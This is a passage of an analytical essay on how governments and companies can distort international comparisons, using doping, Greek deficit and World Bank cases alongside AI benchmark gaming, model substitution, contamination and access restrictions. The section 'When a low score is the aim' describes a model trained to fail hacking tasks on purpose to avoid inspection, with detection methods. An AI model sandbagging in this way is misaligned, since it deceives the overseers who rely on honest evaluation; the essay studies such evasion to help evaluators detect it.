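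Selection can also turn luck into an apparent achievement. AI test scores vary from run to run, partly because models answer somewhat randomly. Suppose a model's true score is 60 and repeated scores vary around it in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3, so that about two-thirds of them fall between 57 and 63. If the supplier runs the test several times and submits only the best score, that score will on average be

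60 + 3 × *k*,

where *k* depends on the number of runs. For ten runs *k* is about 1.54, which gives 64.6.

| Runs | *k* | Average of the best score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 60.0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 61.7 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 63.5 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 64.6 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 65.6 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 66.7 |

The first few extra runs help the most, and they can easily reverse a ranking. Suppose a rival model has a true score of 63 and its supplier tests it once. The weaker model comes out ahead about 24% of the time if it also gets one run, but about 68% of the time if its supplier can choose the best of ten.

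The best-documented dispute over withholding data and restricting access in AI involves companies, not states. Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors type a request, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Its operator, LMArena, turns the votes into scores that account for the strength of each model's opponents. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) combined data on about 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers, and sampled contests between January and March 2025 to find unreleased models that companies were testing privately.

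*The Leaderboard Illusion* counted 27 private versions from Meta in the run-up to the release of its Llama 4 models, 10 from Google, and none from academic laboratories. A company could test many versions, publish one and never disclose the scores of the others. The paper's conference version adds that the provider with 27 private versions publicly released one model, which ranked second on the leaderboard.

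Singh and colleagues then tried the method themselves. They submitted two identical copies of a small model without telling LMArena that the models were the same. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models in between. The margins of error were about 20 points either way, so the difference could easily be chance, but a company allowed to pick would publish the higher score. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

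How much a company gains from this is in dispute. Singh and colleagues also ran a simulation, but their paper reports the result inconsistently, giving a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that these numbers depend on a spread of scores that the researchers chose arbitrarily. LMArena's own analysis found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which shrank towards zero as new votes came in. LMArena also replied that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that any provider could test several versions. Both sides had an interest in the outcome, since several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had models on the leaderboard, and LMArena was defending its own product.

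LMArena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, distinguishes between choosing a lucky score and choosing a better model. Suppose the ten candidates are different versions of a model. Their true scores vary around 60 with a standard deviation of 1.8, and luck in testing adds a standard deviation of 2.4. The combined standard deviation is again 3 (1.8² + 2.4² = 3²), so the best of ten still scores about 64.6. The chosen version's true score is about 61.7 on average, so it is better than a typical candidate. The other 2.9 points of its measured score are luck and would disappear in a fresh test.

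LMArena is right that fresh votes remove the luck. Under the rules in LMArena (2025), a score collected before a model's release is preliminary until enough new votes arrive. But the rejected versions' scores stay hidden. The blogger Simon Willison made this criticism of LMArena's first reply, which stressed that it publishes only the released model's score. The rejected versions' scores would help readers judge how reliably a company builds good models.

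A state could exploit luck more easily than these companies if a shared system accepted one figure a year and never reran the test, because a lucky score would stand until the next edition. The body compiling the figures could retest whatever a state submits, or require the state to declare its runs in advance and report all of them. Singh and colleagues propose similar rules for the leaderboard, including a ban on the withdrawal of scores and a limit of perhaps three private versions per company at a time.

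### Barring companies from giving foreign evaluators access

A government can also prevent an unwelcome result by stopping the test. On 24 September 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to UK AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, whose story appeared in Business Standard. Until then, UK AISI had routinely tested leading models before release under voluntary arrangements with the companies.

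The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Mint's summary of Politico's report. A senior US official said the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models, and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". Earlier in the year, the government had blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to foreign nationals. Sources told CNBC that the government had also begun to approve which organisations received early access to some models, although the White House called participation voluntary, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*.

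By the time of Politico's report, UK AISI had already gone without one important model. Anthropic did not supply Claude Mythos 5.1, the first of its models that the institute had not tested before release, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Anthropic's announcement said that only a set of US organisations had the model. It also said the company was working with the US government to extend access to foreign partners as quickly as possible, as quoted by Stan (2026) in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. At around the same time, UK AISI did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

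It is uncertain whether the White House's request caused the gap. Politico reported that Anthropic appeared to have followed the request, but Bloomberg reported that Anthropic gave the institute no explanation, and the press accounts give no date for the request. Restricting the release to American organisations does not fully explain the gap either. Ticong notes in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that the British institute tested the earlier Mythos 5 even though Anthropic had restricted it in the same way.

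On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its request to restrict access. Representatives of Trump and the two companies did not immediately comment, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The next day Narayan, by now Britain's AI minister, announced that the institute would have access to the most powerful models before release. According to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, when asked how durable this was, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

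If UK AISI had published a table of its pre-release tests in late September, the table would have included GPT-6 Astra but not Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. Readers might have concluded, without justification, that Mythos 5.1 had failed, that Anthropic had something to hide, or that the British testers had not bothered to test it. If the missing model was the most capable, a chart of the highest score over time could also have understated how fast AI was advancing.

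The stated reason was security, which is plausible. A government might well want to patch its own systems before a model that is good at hacking goes abroad, even to an ally. Nothing in the reports suggests that the White House feared how American models would compare. The case matters because a government was apparently able to interrupt foreign testing with a request to two companies, and the same request would work as well for a government that expected an embarrassing result. If China asked its developers to keep unreleased models from foreign testers and gave the same explanation, outsiders would have as much reason to suspect its motives as the White House's.

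### How missing data bias a ranking

Missing scores bias a comparison when the reason they are missing is related to the scores themselves. If countries failed to report purely by chance, the comparison would be less precise but would not favour anyone in particular. Suppose ten countries have true scores of 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 100, which average 55. If the three lowest-scoring countries withhold their scores, the average of the rest is 70, and the country that honestly reported 40 ranks last. If governments instead keep their highest capability scores secret, the reported average is too low.

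When a state withholds data, the body compiling it can leave the gap, fill it with an estimate (imputation) or publish a range. For example, an index might average ten equally weighted indicators, each scored from 0 to 100. Country X scores 60 on nine of them and 10 on the tenth, but withholds the tenth score. Country Y reports all ten and averages 57.

| Treatment of X's missing indicator | X's published score | X compared with Y, at 57 |
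|---|---|---|
| None needed, because X reports honestly | 55 | Below |
| Leave the gap and average the other nine | 60 | Above |
| Impute 45, the average of other countries | 58.5 | Above |
| Publish a range, from 0 to 100 on the missing indicator | 54 to 64 | Undecided |

The simplest treatment is to leave the gap, which avoids inventing a number. But if the index averages the remaining scores, X gains five points by withholding. The compiler could instead give X no overall score. That avoids a false figure, but it lets X escape the comparison by withholding one bad result, and it also excludes a country that could not afford the test.

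Imputation works best when there is good outside evidence. The University of Maryland produced a substitute for the missing US inventory using the data and methods behind EPA's earlier ones. It estimated 2024 emissions at roughly 5,300 million tonnes of greenhouse gases, up 0.2% on 2023, according to Lyon. The Rhodium Group, a research firm, estimated that emissions fell by 0.5% that year, according to TAG24's *US greenhouse gas emissions increased in 2025 amid cold winter and*. The two estimates may not count exactly the same things, but they give different answers on whether US emissions rose or fell in 2024. The disagreement hardly matters for a ranking of total emissions, because a difference of less than 1% would not move the United States from second place behind China.

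Missing AI scores are harder to estimate. Other countries' average score says little about one country's unreleased model, and last year's score may come from a much weaker system. An estimate also looks as precise as a measurement once it is in the table, so whoever compiles the table should at least mark estimates and publish the method behind them.

A range represents the uncertainty more accurately. In an index like this one, its width is the weight of the missing indicators multiplied by the length of the scale. For X, that is 10% of 100, or 10 points. If X withheld indicators carrying half the weight, the range would be 50 points wide and nearly useless. Outside evidence can narrow the range. If independent tests showed that X's missing score was no higher than 30, its total would lie between 54 and 57, and X could at best tie with Y.

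Readers who want a single number, however, may well take the middle of the range. For X that is 59, which puts it back above Y. Ranking countries by the bottom of the range removes the reward for withholding, since X would get 54 instead of the 55 it would have earned by reporting. But this amounts to scoring gaps as zero, and is just as unfair to countries that cannot run the test. A compiler could keep the range and print the reason for each gap beside it: no capacity to test, late data, classified data, or access refused. The supplier might lie about the reason, but the compiler can record a refusal itself because it knows what it asked for and when.

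## Altering data and test conditions

A state can avoid leaving a gap in its data by supplying a figure that looks complete but is wrong. It can edit the records, redefine what officials count, submit a model other than the one in use, or prepare a model for the test. The number of accomplices needed ranges from hardly any to many, depending on the method. Accusations are risky because honest suppliers can leave many of the same traces.

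### Editing records

The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) sets anti-doping rules for international sport, and until 2015 its only accredited laboratory in Russia was in Moscow. The Court of Arbitration for Sport's ruling on that laboratory's data, *World Anti-Doping Agency v. Russian Anti-Doping Agency*, describes two rounds of record editing. In the first, according to a 2016 investigation for WADA, a deputy sports minister decided which Russian athletes with suspicious samples to "save". The laboratory then stopped analysing those samples, reported them to WADA as negative and falsified its own database to match.

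The scheme needed laboratory staff, the ministry, and someone at RUSADA, the Russian anti-doping agency, to match bottle numbers to names. So many people knew about it that it was always hard to keep secret. The laboratory's former director went public in May 2016, and in October 2017 a whistleblower gave WADA a copy of the database covering samples from 2012 to 2015. The database contained suspicious first results that the laboratory had neither reported nor followed up.

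In September 2018 WADA readmitted RUSADA on the condition that the agency and the sports ministry deliver the authentic database by the end of the year. By then the Russian Investigative Committee, a federal body, controlled the laboratory. WADA's team travelled to Moscow on 17 December but left without the data because the two sides could not agree on access. The team copied the data between 10 and 17 January 2019, after the deadline.

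The second round of editing took place around those visits. RUSADA did not dispute that the laboratory's system administrator had carried out operations like these, but called them maintenance:

- On 17 December, the administrator set the server's clock back to 2015, deleted at least 450 database backups and overwrote the disk's free space with zeros, which made earlier deletions unrecoverable. The administrator then deleted the log entries for these commands.
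- Between 1 and 9 January, 19,982 files and folders disappeared from the server and the laboratory's instruments.
- On 8 January, the administrator replaced the database with an older version while the clock read May 2015, so that the older version seemed to have been there all along. An attempt to restore the correct date mixed up the day and the month, and set the clock to 1 August.
- On 16 January, with WADA's team still copying, the administrator formatted a disk on a second server.

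The explanations for this were weak. Russian experts said the administrator had deleted the backups to free up space, but the disk was about 93% empty. The administrator said the system had been unstable, but a technical report that RUSADA itself filed found no sign of instability.

Somebody also forged messages between laboratory staff. Three messages had changed, ten were new and 25 were missing. One that originally read "Tim, we will soon be giving it" had become a proposal to include a colleague in a scheme to make clean samples look dirty and collect money from athletes. The forgeries made the former director look like an extortionist. Russian experts had pointed the messages out to WADA, presumably because the messages seemed to support Russia's account.

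Comparing the whistleblower's copy with the 2019 database exposed the changes, but RUSADA objected that nobody could show the whistleblower's copy was genuine. WADA's forensic experts answered this reasonable objection using only the Moscow disks. They recovered deleted files containing the original wording of the altered messages. The altered messages also had identification numbers that did not follow the order of their dates, and their text was too long for the original space, so the database had split it between two places. The recovered files matched the whistleblower's copy, which gave the court good reason to trust that copy on the remaining messages. Recovered backups also showed changes to test records. One athlete's suspicious testosterone ratio had become normal, and another athlete's record no longer mentioned a suspected banned drug.

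The court found that the alterations were deliberate. They were made while a state body controlled the laboratory, but the court did not establish who had ordered them, and WADA did not accuse RUSADA of making them. The court held RUSADA liable anyway, because otherwise any government could sabotage the data and leave its anti-doping agency to plead innocence. RUSADA (2021) complained that it had been punished for violating an obligation that "in principle it could not fulfill".

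For two years from December 2020, Russians could compete at the Olympics and world championships only as neutrals, without their flag or anthem, according to the Court of Arbitration for Sport's *CAS Decision in the Arbitration WADA v. RUSADA* (2020). WADA had asked for four years. Russia also lost the right to host those events, and RUSADA had to pay $1.27 million towards the investigation and a fine of up to $100,000. In the panel's view, nobody will ever know how many athletes cheated because of the fabrications, according to an Associated Press report carried by CJME.

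A state could edit AI test records in much the same way. An institute's records include transcripts, grades and a list of runs, and one administrator could delete the runs that went badly if a superior agreed. The investigators in Moscow succeeded because they had over 23 terabytes of data, including whole disks, and somebody had kept an earlier copy. A compiling body that receives only a spreadsheet of percentages would have neither the underlying data nor an earlier copy. It could protect itself with little effort by taking its own copy of the transcripts on the day of the test, before anybody knows which results will be embarrassing.

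### Changing definitions

A government can also lower a reported figure without altering the underlying records, by changing what the figure includes. Greece used this method, along with outright falsification, to understate its budget deficit. According to the European Commission's *Report on Greek Government Deficit and Debt Statistics* (2010), Greece told Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, in April 2009 that its 2008 deficit was 5.0% of GDP, then raised the figure to 7.7% on 21 October, after a change of government. It also raised the planned deficit for 2009 from 3.7% to 12.5%, but that increase partly reflected the economic crisis and election-year overspending, so it is a poor measure of misreporting.

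Greece understated its deficit partly by misclassifying payments. Under EU rules, putting money into an unprofitable public company counts as spending and increases the deficit, but buying shares as an investment does not. Greece had recorded payments to two unprofitable companies, Themis and Tram, as share purchases. When lenders called on the state to pay debts it had guaranteed, the accounting office recorded nothing if it assumed that the borrower would pay the money back. Greece also recorded only a small part of the military equipment it received between 1997 and 2003, because information on deliveries was confidential. Correcting this added 1.9% of GDP to the deficit for 2000 alone.

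The European Commission thought the payments to public companies had probably been misclassified for lack of information, but it accused the accounting office of being unwilling to follow the rules on guarantees. It described three other items as deliberate misreporting. In one, the office's debt division had calculated an interest adjustment of €495 million, but the office reported €45 million to the statisticians. The other two involved €210 million from cancelled financial contracts and €300 million from abolished accounts. Together, the three items understated the deficit by €960 million.

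Greece's misreporting involved the finance ministry, its accounting office and the national statistical service, which was not independent of the ministry. Officials sometimes exchanged figures by telephone, with no written record, so it was hard to establish who was responsible. Eurostat had visited Greece repeatedly since 2004 but had no power to audit. Its rules relied on countries cooperating in good faith and were not designed for deliberate misreporting. The EU introduced fines for deliberate misreporting only later.

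Greece had understated its deficit before. In 2000 an official report put the 1999 deficit at 1.6% of GDP, but later revisions raised it to 5.8%, according to *The Greek data crises*. Greece had therefore never met the deficit condition for joining the euro.

Corrections can also introduce errors. In October 2009 the Greek finance ministry told the statisticians to add €2.5 billion of hospital debts to the 2008 deficit, without evidence that the debts belonged in that year. The European Commission did not suggest a motive, but a new government can benefit from a bad figure if voters blame the previous government for it.

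Correcting the figures was also risky for the statisticians. In January 2013, court cases opened against Andreas Georgiou, who had led the statistics office when it corrected the 2009 figures, and two other managers. A former employee had accused them over the figures, which some Greeks suspected had been inflated to justify the lenders' austerity programme. The day after the cases opened, the Commission confirmed that the figures were accurate, according to Agence Europe's *Commission attests to accuracy of Greek deficit figures* (2013).

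Definitions are less settled in AI than in public accounting, so a government has more room to choose a convenient one. Suppose a faulty AI dosing tool harms 200 patients in 40 hospitals. Suppose the country's developers have also built six large models, using 2, 4, 7, 9, 12 and 30 units of compute, where one unit is 10²⁵ calculations. The developer of the 12-unit model used 8 units for initial training and 4 later to improve the model's coding ability. The developer of the 30-unit model used all 30 in one stage.

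| What officials count | Definition | National count |
|---|---|---|
| AI incidents | Each patient harmed | 200 |
| AI incidents | Each hospital affected | 40 |
| AI incidents | Each underlying fault | 1 |
| Frontier models (the most advanced ones) | More than 1 unit of compute | 6 |
| Frontier models | More than 10 units | 2 |
| Training runs above 10 units | All the training of one model is one run | 2 |
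| Training runs above 10 units | Each stage of training is a separate run | 1 |

Each of these definitions is defensible, and none requires an official to record a false number. One ministry can issue the guidance, and everyone below it can follow the guidance honestly. Digit tests, which are used to detect invented numbers in economic data, would show nothing wrong.

A change of definition usually leaves public evidence, because the definition is written down somewhere and the count jumps in the year it changes. The body compiling the figures could ask for the underlying list of faults, hospitals and patients, or the compute used at each stage, and apply one definition to every country. It could also ask a country that changes its definition to publish a year of results under both. Neither approach works if officials recorded only events that met the narrow definition.

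### Submitting a different model

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model. In its launch announcement, quoted in Willison's *llama 4*, Meta promoted the model's score of 1417 on LMArena's public leaderboard, which put it just below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and above OpenAI's GPT-4o. Testers then noticed that the model on the leaderboard was not the one people could download, according to heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*.

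Meta had partly disclosed this. The announcement attributed the score to "an experimental chat version", and the name on the leaderboard ended in "Experimental". heise pointed out that LMArena's rules did not specifically forbid customised versions. According to AI News, Meta said that the version was "chat optimized" and that the company had been experimenting with several. But a reader who saw the score beside the name Maverick could easily have assumed that the score belonged to the downloadable model.

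In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena replied that "Meta's interpretation of our policy did not match what we expect from model providers". It said Meta should have made clearer that it had customised the model to suit human preferences. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the model's contests, changed its policy and added the released version to the leaderboard. That version ranked 32nd, according to a social media post of 11 April quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

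Part of the experimental version's advantage came from how it presented its answers. That version fell from second place to fifth when LMArena adjusted for features such as answer length and formatting, according to The Decoder. A model can therefore do well on a test by learning what its judges prefer, without getting better at the task.

A company did this without state involvement, but a state could do the same with very few accomplices. Some engineers would have to prepare the special version and a manager would have to submit it, but the institute running the test would not need to know. If the government also ran the institute, the institute's staff could switch versions after the model arrived.

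Testing a special version of a model leaves a difference between the tested model and the one in use. Outsiders found this difference easily with Maverick because Meta had published the released model. If a company keeps its model on its own computers, customers can still send it the test questions and compare the scores. However, the company could recognise a tester's account and send those questions to the special version. Attestation, a signed statement about which model produced a result, could make this substitution harder.

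A mismatch does not prove an intention to deceive, because institutes often test models before release, and developers may then fix faults, add safeguards or change the model's standing instructions. A compiling body could reasonably ask for a list of these changes and repeat a sample of the test on the released version. If the score then fell from 80% to 60%, the developer would have to explain why.

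### Preparing a model for the test

A supplier can also submit the real model after training it on the test. Suppose a model's true score is 60%, but it has seen 30% of the questions during training and gets 95% of those right. It answers the other 70% of the questions at its usual rate, so its score is

0.30 × 95% + 0.70 × 60% = 28.5% + 42% = 70.5%.

The gain is the share of questions seen multiplied by the difference between the score on seen questions and the true score. Here that is 0.30 × 35, or 10.5 points. Weaker models gain more because they would otherwise have got more of the seen questions wrong.

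| True score | Score after seeing 30% of the questions | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 56.5% | 16.5 |
| 60% | 70.5% | 10.5 |
| 80% | 84.5% | 4.5 |

A contaminated model with a true score of 60% would therefore beat an honest model that scores 68%.

This can be the hardest of the four methods to notice. A developer's data team can add public benchmark questions to the training data on its own. Private questions are harder to get, but institutes that write or grade the tasks hold copies, as in the International Network's third joint test. One official at an institute could pass them to a developer in the same country.

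Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, found a direct way to detect some contamination. They gave models a few solved examples and one test question, then let them keep writing after the answer. Some models wrote out further questions from the same test with the correct answers, none of which were in the prompt. One model reproduced a spelling mistake, "examble", from the original test.

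Qin and colleagues tried this on 20 benchmarks with early-stage models from four Chinese companies (Baidu, DeepSeek, Tencent and Xiaomi). Baidu's model reproduced 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test, and 85% of the questions in OpenBookQA, a science test. DeepSeek's model reproduced 9% of the HumanEval problems and none of the OpenBookQA questions. The researchers then recalculated each model's average, marking every reproduced question as wrong.

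| Developer of the model | Original average | Average with reproduced questions marked wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Baidu | 85.17 | 68.55 |
| Xiaomi | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| Tencent | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| DeepSeek | 77.95 | 76.48 |

Baidu's model fell from first to last. Its adjusted score of 68.55 is not an estimate of its true ability, because it could have answered some of the reproduced questions correctly without having seen them. The same adjustment would give the model in the example above a score of 42%, below its true 60%. Scoring that model only on the questions it had not seen would give 60%, provided those questions were as hard as the rest.

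The test can also miss questions that were in the training data, because a model can learn from a question without reciting it later. The results do not show whether Baidu's staff included test questions on purpose, and they are not evidence about the Chinese government.

Developers can also train a model for a particular test without using its questions. Qin and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment that slightly changed the requirements or starting code of 89 familiar programming tasks. One model's success rate fell from 83.8% to 68.0%, and another's from 75.8% to 62.5%. These drops suggest the models had become too closely adapted to the original tasks, although the changed tasks may also have been harder.

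Contamination can raise models' scores without changing their ranking much. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (Xiao and Cheng, 2026) compared the scores of 47 public models on original questions and on reworded versions. No model moved more than three places when ranked by the reworded questions, probably because contamination had raised all their scores by similar amounts. These were older models, from families such as Llama 2 and Qwen1.5.

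The ranking changed much more when only some models had an advantage. Xiao and Cheng also examined small models that other researchers had deliberately trained on test questions. The training gave these models an average advantage of about 19 points on the original wording. On a mathematics test, two of them fell 10 and 17 places when the questions were reworded. One country training on the test is therefore a greater threat to a shared system than old questions that every developer has seen.

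Rewording the questions is a useful check, but a determined cheat can get around it by training a model on the reworded questions. The check caught none of the models that researchers had trained this way, but comparing the models' scores on the reworded questions with their scores on completely new ones revealed the cheating.

A model may also have learned the fact behind an answer, and then new wording makes little difference. In *LeakScale*, Divyansh Singh (2026) built new programming tasks that each depended on one private fact. Singh trained two copies of a model, each on the facts for a different half of the tasks, and compared their results on the same task. Across two models and two kinds of programming, knowing the fact raised scores by 3.2 to 10.7 points. Where the gain was largest, it was 10.66 points on the original tasks and 10.31 on the reworded ones. Someone checking only for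 a drop after rewording would have seen a difference of 0.35 points and missed nearly all the advantage.

New questions that test the same skill with different facts are therefore better evidence than reworded ones. They also cost more to produce, and the compiling body has to keep them from the institutes whose developers it is testing.

### When a low score is the aim

All these contamination checks are meant to detect inflated scores. But a state may want a low score if it faces limits on dangerous capabilities, such as helping to build weapons or breaking into computer networks. States have hidden high numbers before, as when the Moscow laboratory hid positive drug tests and Greece hid part of its deficit.

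Suppose an agreement requires foreign inspections of any model that scores above 50% on a hacking test. A model's true score is 60%, but its developer trains it to fail one in five of the tasks it could solve, so it scores 48% and is not inspected. Xiao and Cheng's check would not detect this, because it flags a model only if it does significantly better on the original tasks than on reworded ones, and this model would score 48% on both. Searching for copied questions would not help either, since the model need not have seen the test.

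A state could also delete successful runs, define "dangerous capability" more narrowly or submit a weaker model. The institute could choose unfavourable settings, such as less time or fewer attempts. If a model has a 20% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt, it has about an 89% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts. A reader judging whether the model is dangerous needs the ten-attempt figure.

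A model can also score low on a test that no one has manipulated. The evaluator may have used poor prompts, or the model's safeguards may have made it refuse to answer. A low score in these cases doesn't show that the model lacks the ability, because it might succeed with a better prompt or without the safeguards.

An evaluator who suspects a model of failing deliberately can test for hidden ability by giving it more attempts and better tools, or training it briefly on similar tasks, and checking whether its score rises more than a little practice should explain. The evaluator can also compare related skills. If a model easily repairs complicated software but cannot find simple flaws in similar software, its hacking score should be investigated further. This comparison is especially useful when a government wants a high programming score for prestige and a low hacking score to avoid inspection,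 because it is hard to fake one score without casting doubt on the other.

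## Political pressure on the body that compiles the comparison

A state can improve its result without changing its own data by influencing the body that compiles the comparison. That body needs money, staff and members, which often come from the states it compares. A government can offer or withhold funds, help choose the body's leaders, argue that its method is unfair, or hint that it might leave. Much of this is ordinary diplomacy, and a country with a sound complaint about the method uses the same words as one that simply dislikes its rank.

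### How China stayed in 78th place

Political pressure on the compilers of the World Bank's Doing Business index is unusually well documented. After the Bank found irregularities in two editions, it hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021) drew on 80,000 documents and interviews with more than three dozen current and former employees.

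In 2017 the Bank was asking its member governments for more capital, and China and other countries were uneasy about how it would recalculate their ownership shares. In the same months, senior Chinese officials complained repeatedly that China's rank of 78th in the previous edition did not reflect its reforms. Jim Yong Kim, then the Bank's president, said he told them, as he told every other country that complained, that the method might need an update but they should concentrate on reforms that would raise their rank under the existing one.

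The draft of the next edition put China 85th. China's score had improved, but the countries ranked near it had improved more. A manager approved the report for printing on 16 October, and Kim's aides called a meeting for the next day. Over the following three days, staff considered several ways to raise China's rank.

| Option | China's rank | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the figures as calculated | 85 | The index's managers and their senior director recommended this |
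| Add Hong Kong, which had its own entry in 5th place | 70 | The Bank's chief executive rejected it for political reasons |
| Add Macao as well | Not calculated | The team collected no data there |
| Count only the better of Beijing and Shanghai | Higher, by an unstated amount | Staff dropped it because it would also have raised similar countries |
| Change three of China's data points | 78 | The Bank published this |

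For the last option, a small group of managers looked for data points that were open to "reasonable question" and could be changed without disturbing other countries' results. They chose one each for starting a business, getting credit and paying taxes. On credit, they gave China more points for a law on secured loans that the team had originally marked down. The change was easy to defend because experts disagreed about the law's effect, and it affected no other country since the law was unique to China. The three changes raised China's score by less than one point but moved it up seven places.

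Chinese officials pressed for a better result. One told Bank staff that everyone would be relieved if China's ranking improved. Another told Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, that she was "the responsible person" for making sure the report acknowledged China's reforms. But Machen and colleagues say they do not mean to imply that Chinese or any other government officials, who often had a legitimate interest in their rankings, acted improperly. In their account, the Bank's own managers worked out how to improve the ranking and made the changes.

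Responsibility inside the Bank is disputed. The investigators concluded that Georgieva and her adviser Simeon Djankov, one of the index's founders, had pressed for specific changes to China's data. They found no proof that Kim directly ordered any illegitimate change, but thought his aides had probably acted on what they believed he wanted. Djankov denied any role in revising the report. Georgieva, who by then led the International Monetary Fund (IMF), said in a statement, "I disagree fundamentally with the findings and interpretations" (Gold, 2021, *World Bank scraps Doing Business rankings due to data irregularities*). In October 2021 the IMF's executive board announced that the evidence did not conclusively show that she had played an improper role, and she kept her post.

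### Paid advice and private suspicions

A draft list for the 2020 edition of the countries that had improved most put Jordan first and Saudi Arabia second. Djankov, by then a director in the department responsible for the index, told the team to find a way to move Jordan off the top. An employee went to Jordan to check its reforms and reported that the data were correct. The team instead raised Saudi Arabia's score by adding a point on the treatment of debts and reducing the recorded time companies needed to comply with a new value added tax. Djankov said the idea came from two senior officials in the Bank's Middle East department, who denied it.

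Saudi Arabia was paying the Bank for advice, some of it on the subjects the index measured, and a high rank would make that advice look effective. Machen and colleagues thought the changes were probably meant to reward Saudi Arabia for its importance to the Bank, including these contracts. They warned that selling such advice can look like a scheme in which countries pay for a better rank. A compiler with this conflict of interest may favour a country even if that country has made no improper request.

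Azerbaijan had the opposite experience. Djankov suspected that its government had influenced the private contributors who supplied the data. The team checked and confirmed most of the country's reforms, but Djankov still had it leave three out. This lowered Azerbaijan's score by nearly two points and removed it from the list of top improvers. Djankov defended the decision by citing an unwritten rule for holding back suspect reforms, the "Uzbekistan Protocol", but others on the team denied that it was an established principle. A compiler that suspects manipulation can therefore introduce distortions of its own, particularly if one manager can act on a suspicion without proving it.

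The employees who changed the figures knew the changes were inappropriate. In 2017 they understood that the instructions came from the top of the Bank and feared for their jobs. In the later case, Djankov told a team meeting that he had contacts in the ethics office and would find out if anyone complained. Some employees on short contracts also risked losing the right to stay in the United States. Staff did not raise their concerns with the department's management until Djankov had left.

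The World Bank paused the index after employees reported the irregularities internally in June 2020. It later ended the index and published corrected data for past years. The index's successor, Business Ready, first appeared in 2024. The Bank publishes the new index's raw data, lets outsiders reproduce the scores and limits the team's contact with governments.

These safeguards would have helped only partly in 2017. Anyone recalculating China's score from the altered data would have got the altered score. Publishing the data would have let a lawyer question the extra points for the lending law, but experts disagreed about that law, so the lawyer might well have concluded that it deserved them. Limits on contact with the team would not have stopped Chinese officials from lobbying Kim and Georgieva. Preventing that would require extending the limits to the organisation's leaders or giving those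 leaders no power over the figures.

### When a competing government runs the tests

In AI, the compiler may itself be a government with a stake in the result. A White House plan directs CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, to evaluate Chinese models. Its first such evaluation, reported in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20% more software and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model. When testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

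US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department oversees CAISI, presented the evaluation as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI" and said it was clear that "American AI dominates". Readers have good reason to look closely at choices that favour American models, although Lutnick's enthusiasm doesn't make the test wrong.

CAISI has also published results favorable to Chinese models. In its December 2025 evaluation of Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, the model scored 93.1% on one mathematics test, compared with 91.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world when it was released.

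The findings on cost changed direction too. In 2025 CAISI found that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best for similar performance. CAISI (2026) then found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks. Both findings depend on which American model the evaluators picked. For V4 Pro, only GPT-5.4 mini met their criteria of similar ability and price.

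### The claim of an eight-month gap

The most quoted result of the V4 Pro evaluation is that the model lagged the American frontier by about eight months. CAISI tested it on nine benchmarks in five fields, then estimated each model's overall ability with a method borrowed from school examinations. The method gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

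1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

The two numbers come from fitting this formula to the results of many models on many tasks. CAISI rescaled the abilities so that each additional 200 points roughly triples the odds of success. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260, so if V4 Pro had an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93% of the time. CAISI judged that V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

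The size of the gap depends heavily on which benchmarks are included and how much weight each one gets. The table below uses simple averages of CAISI's published scores. CAISI uses a different method, but simple averages show the effect more clearly.

| Scores included | GPT-5.5's average lead over V4 Pro |
|---|---|
| All nine benchmarks, weighted equally | 14 points |
| All five fields, weighted equally | 20 points |
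| Six benchmarks, leaving out the three with the widest gaps | 4 points |

The three benchmarks with the widest gaps cover hacking, abstract reasoning and rewriting software in another programming language. An evaluator could make V4 Pro look nearly level by leaving them out, or far behind by giving them more weight. CAISI weighted the five fields equally in its model, which is defensible but widens the gap in these simple averages. CAISI also said that it had committed to its benchmarks in advance and had not chosen them for their results. Committing in advance helps guard against picking the worst results afterwards, but an evaluator can still choose benchmarks that it expects to favour its own side.

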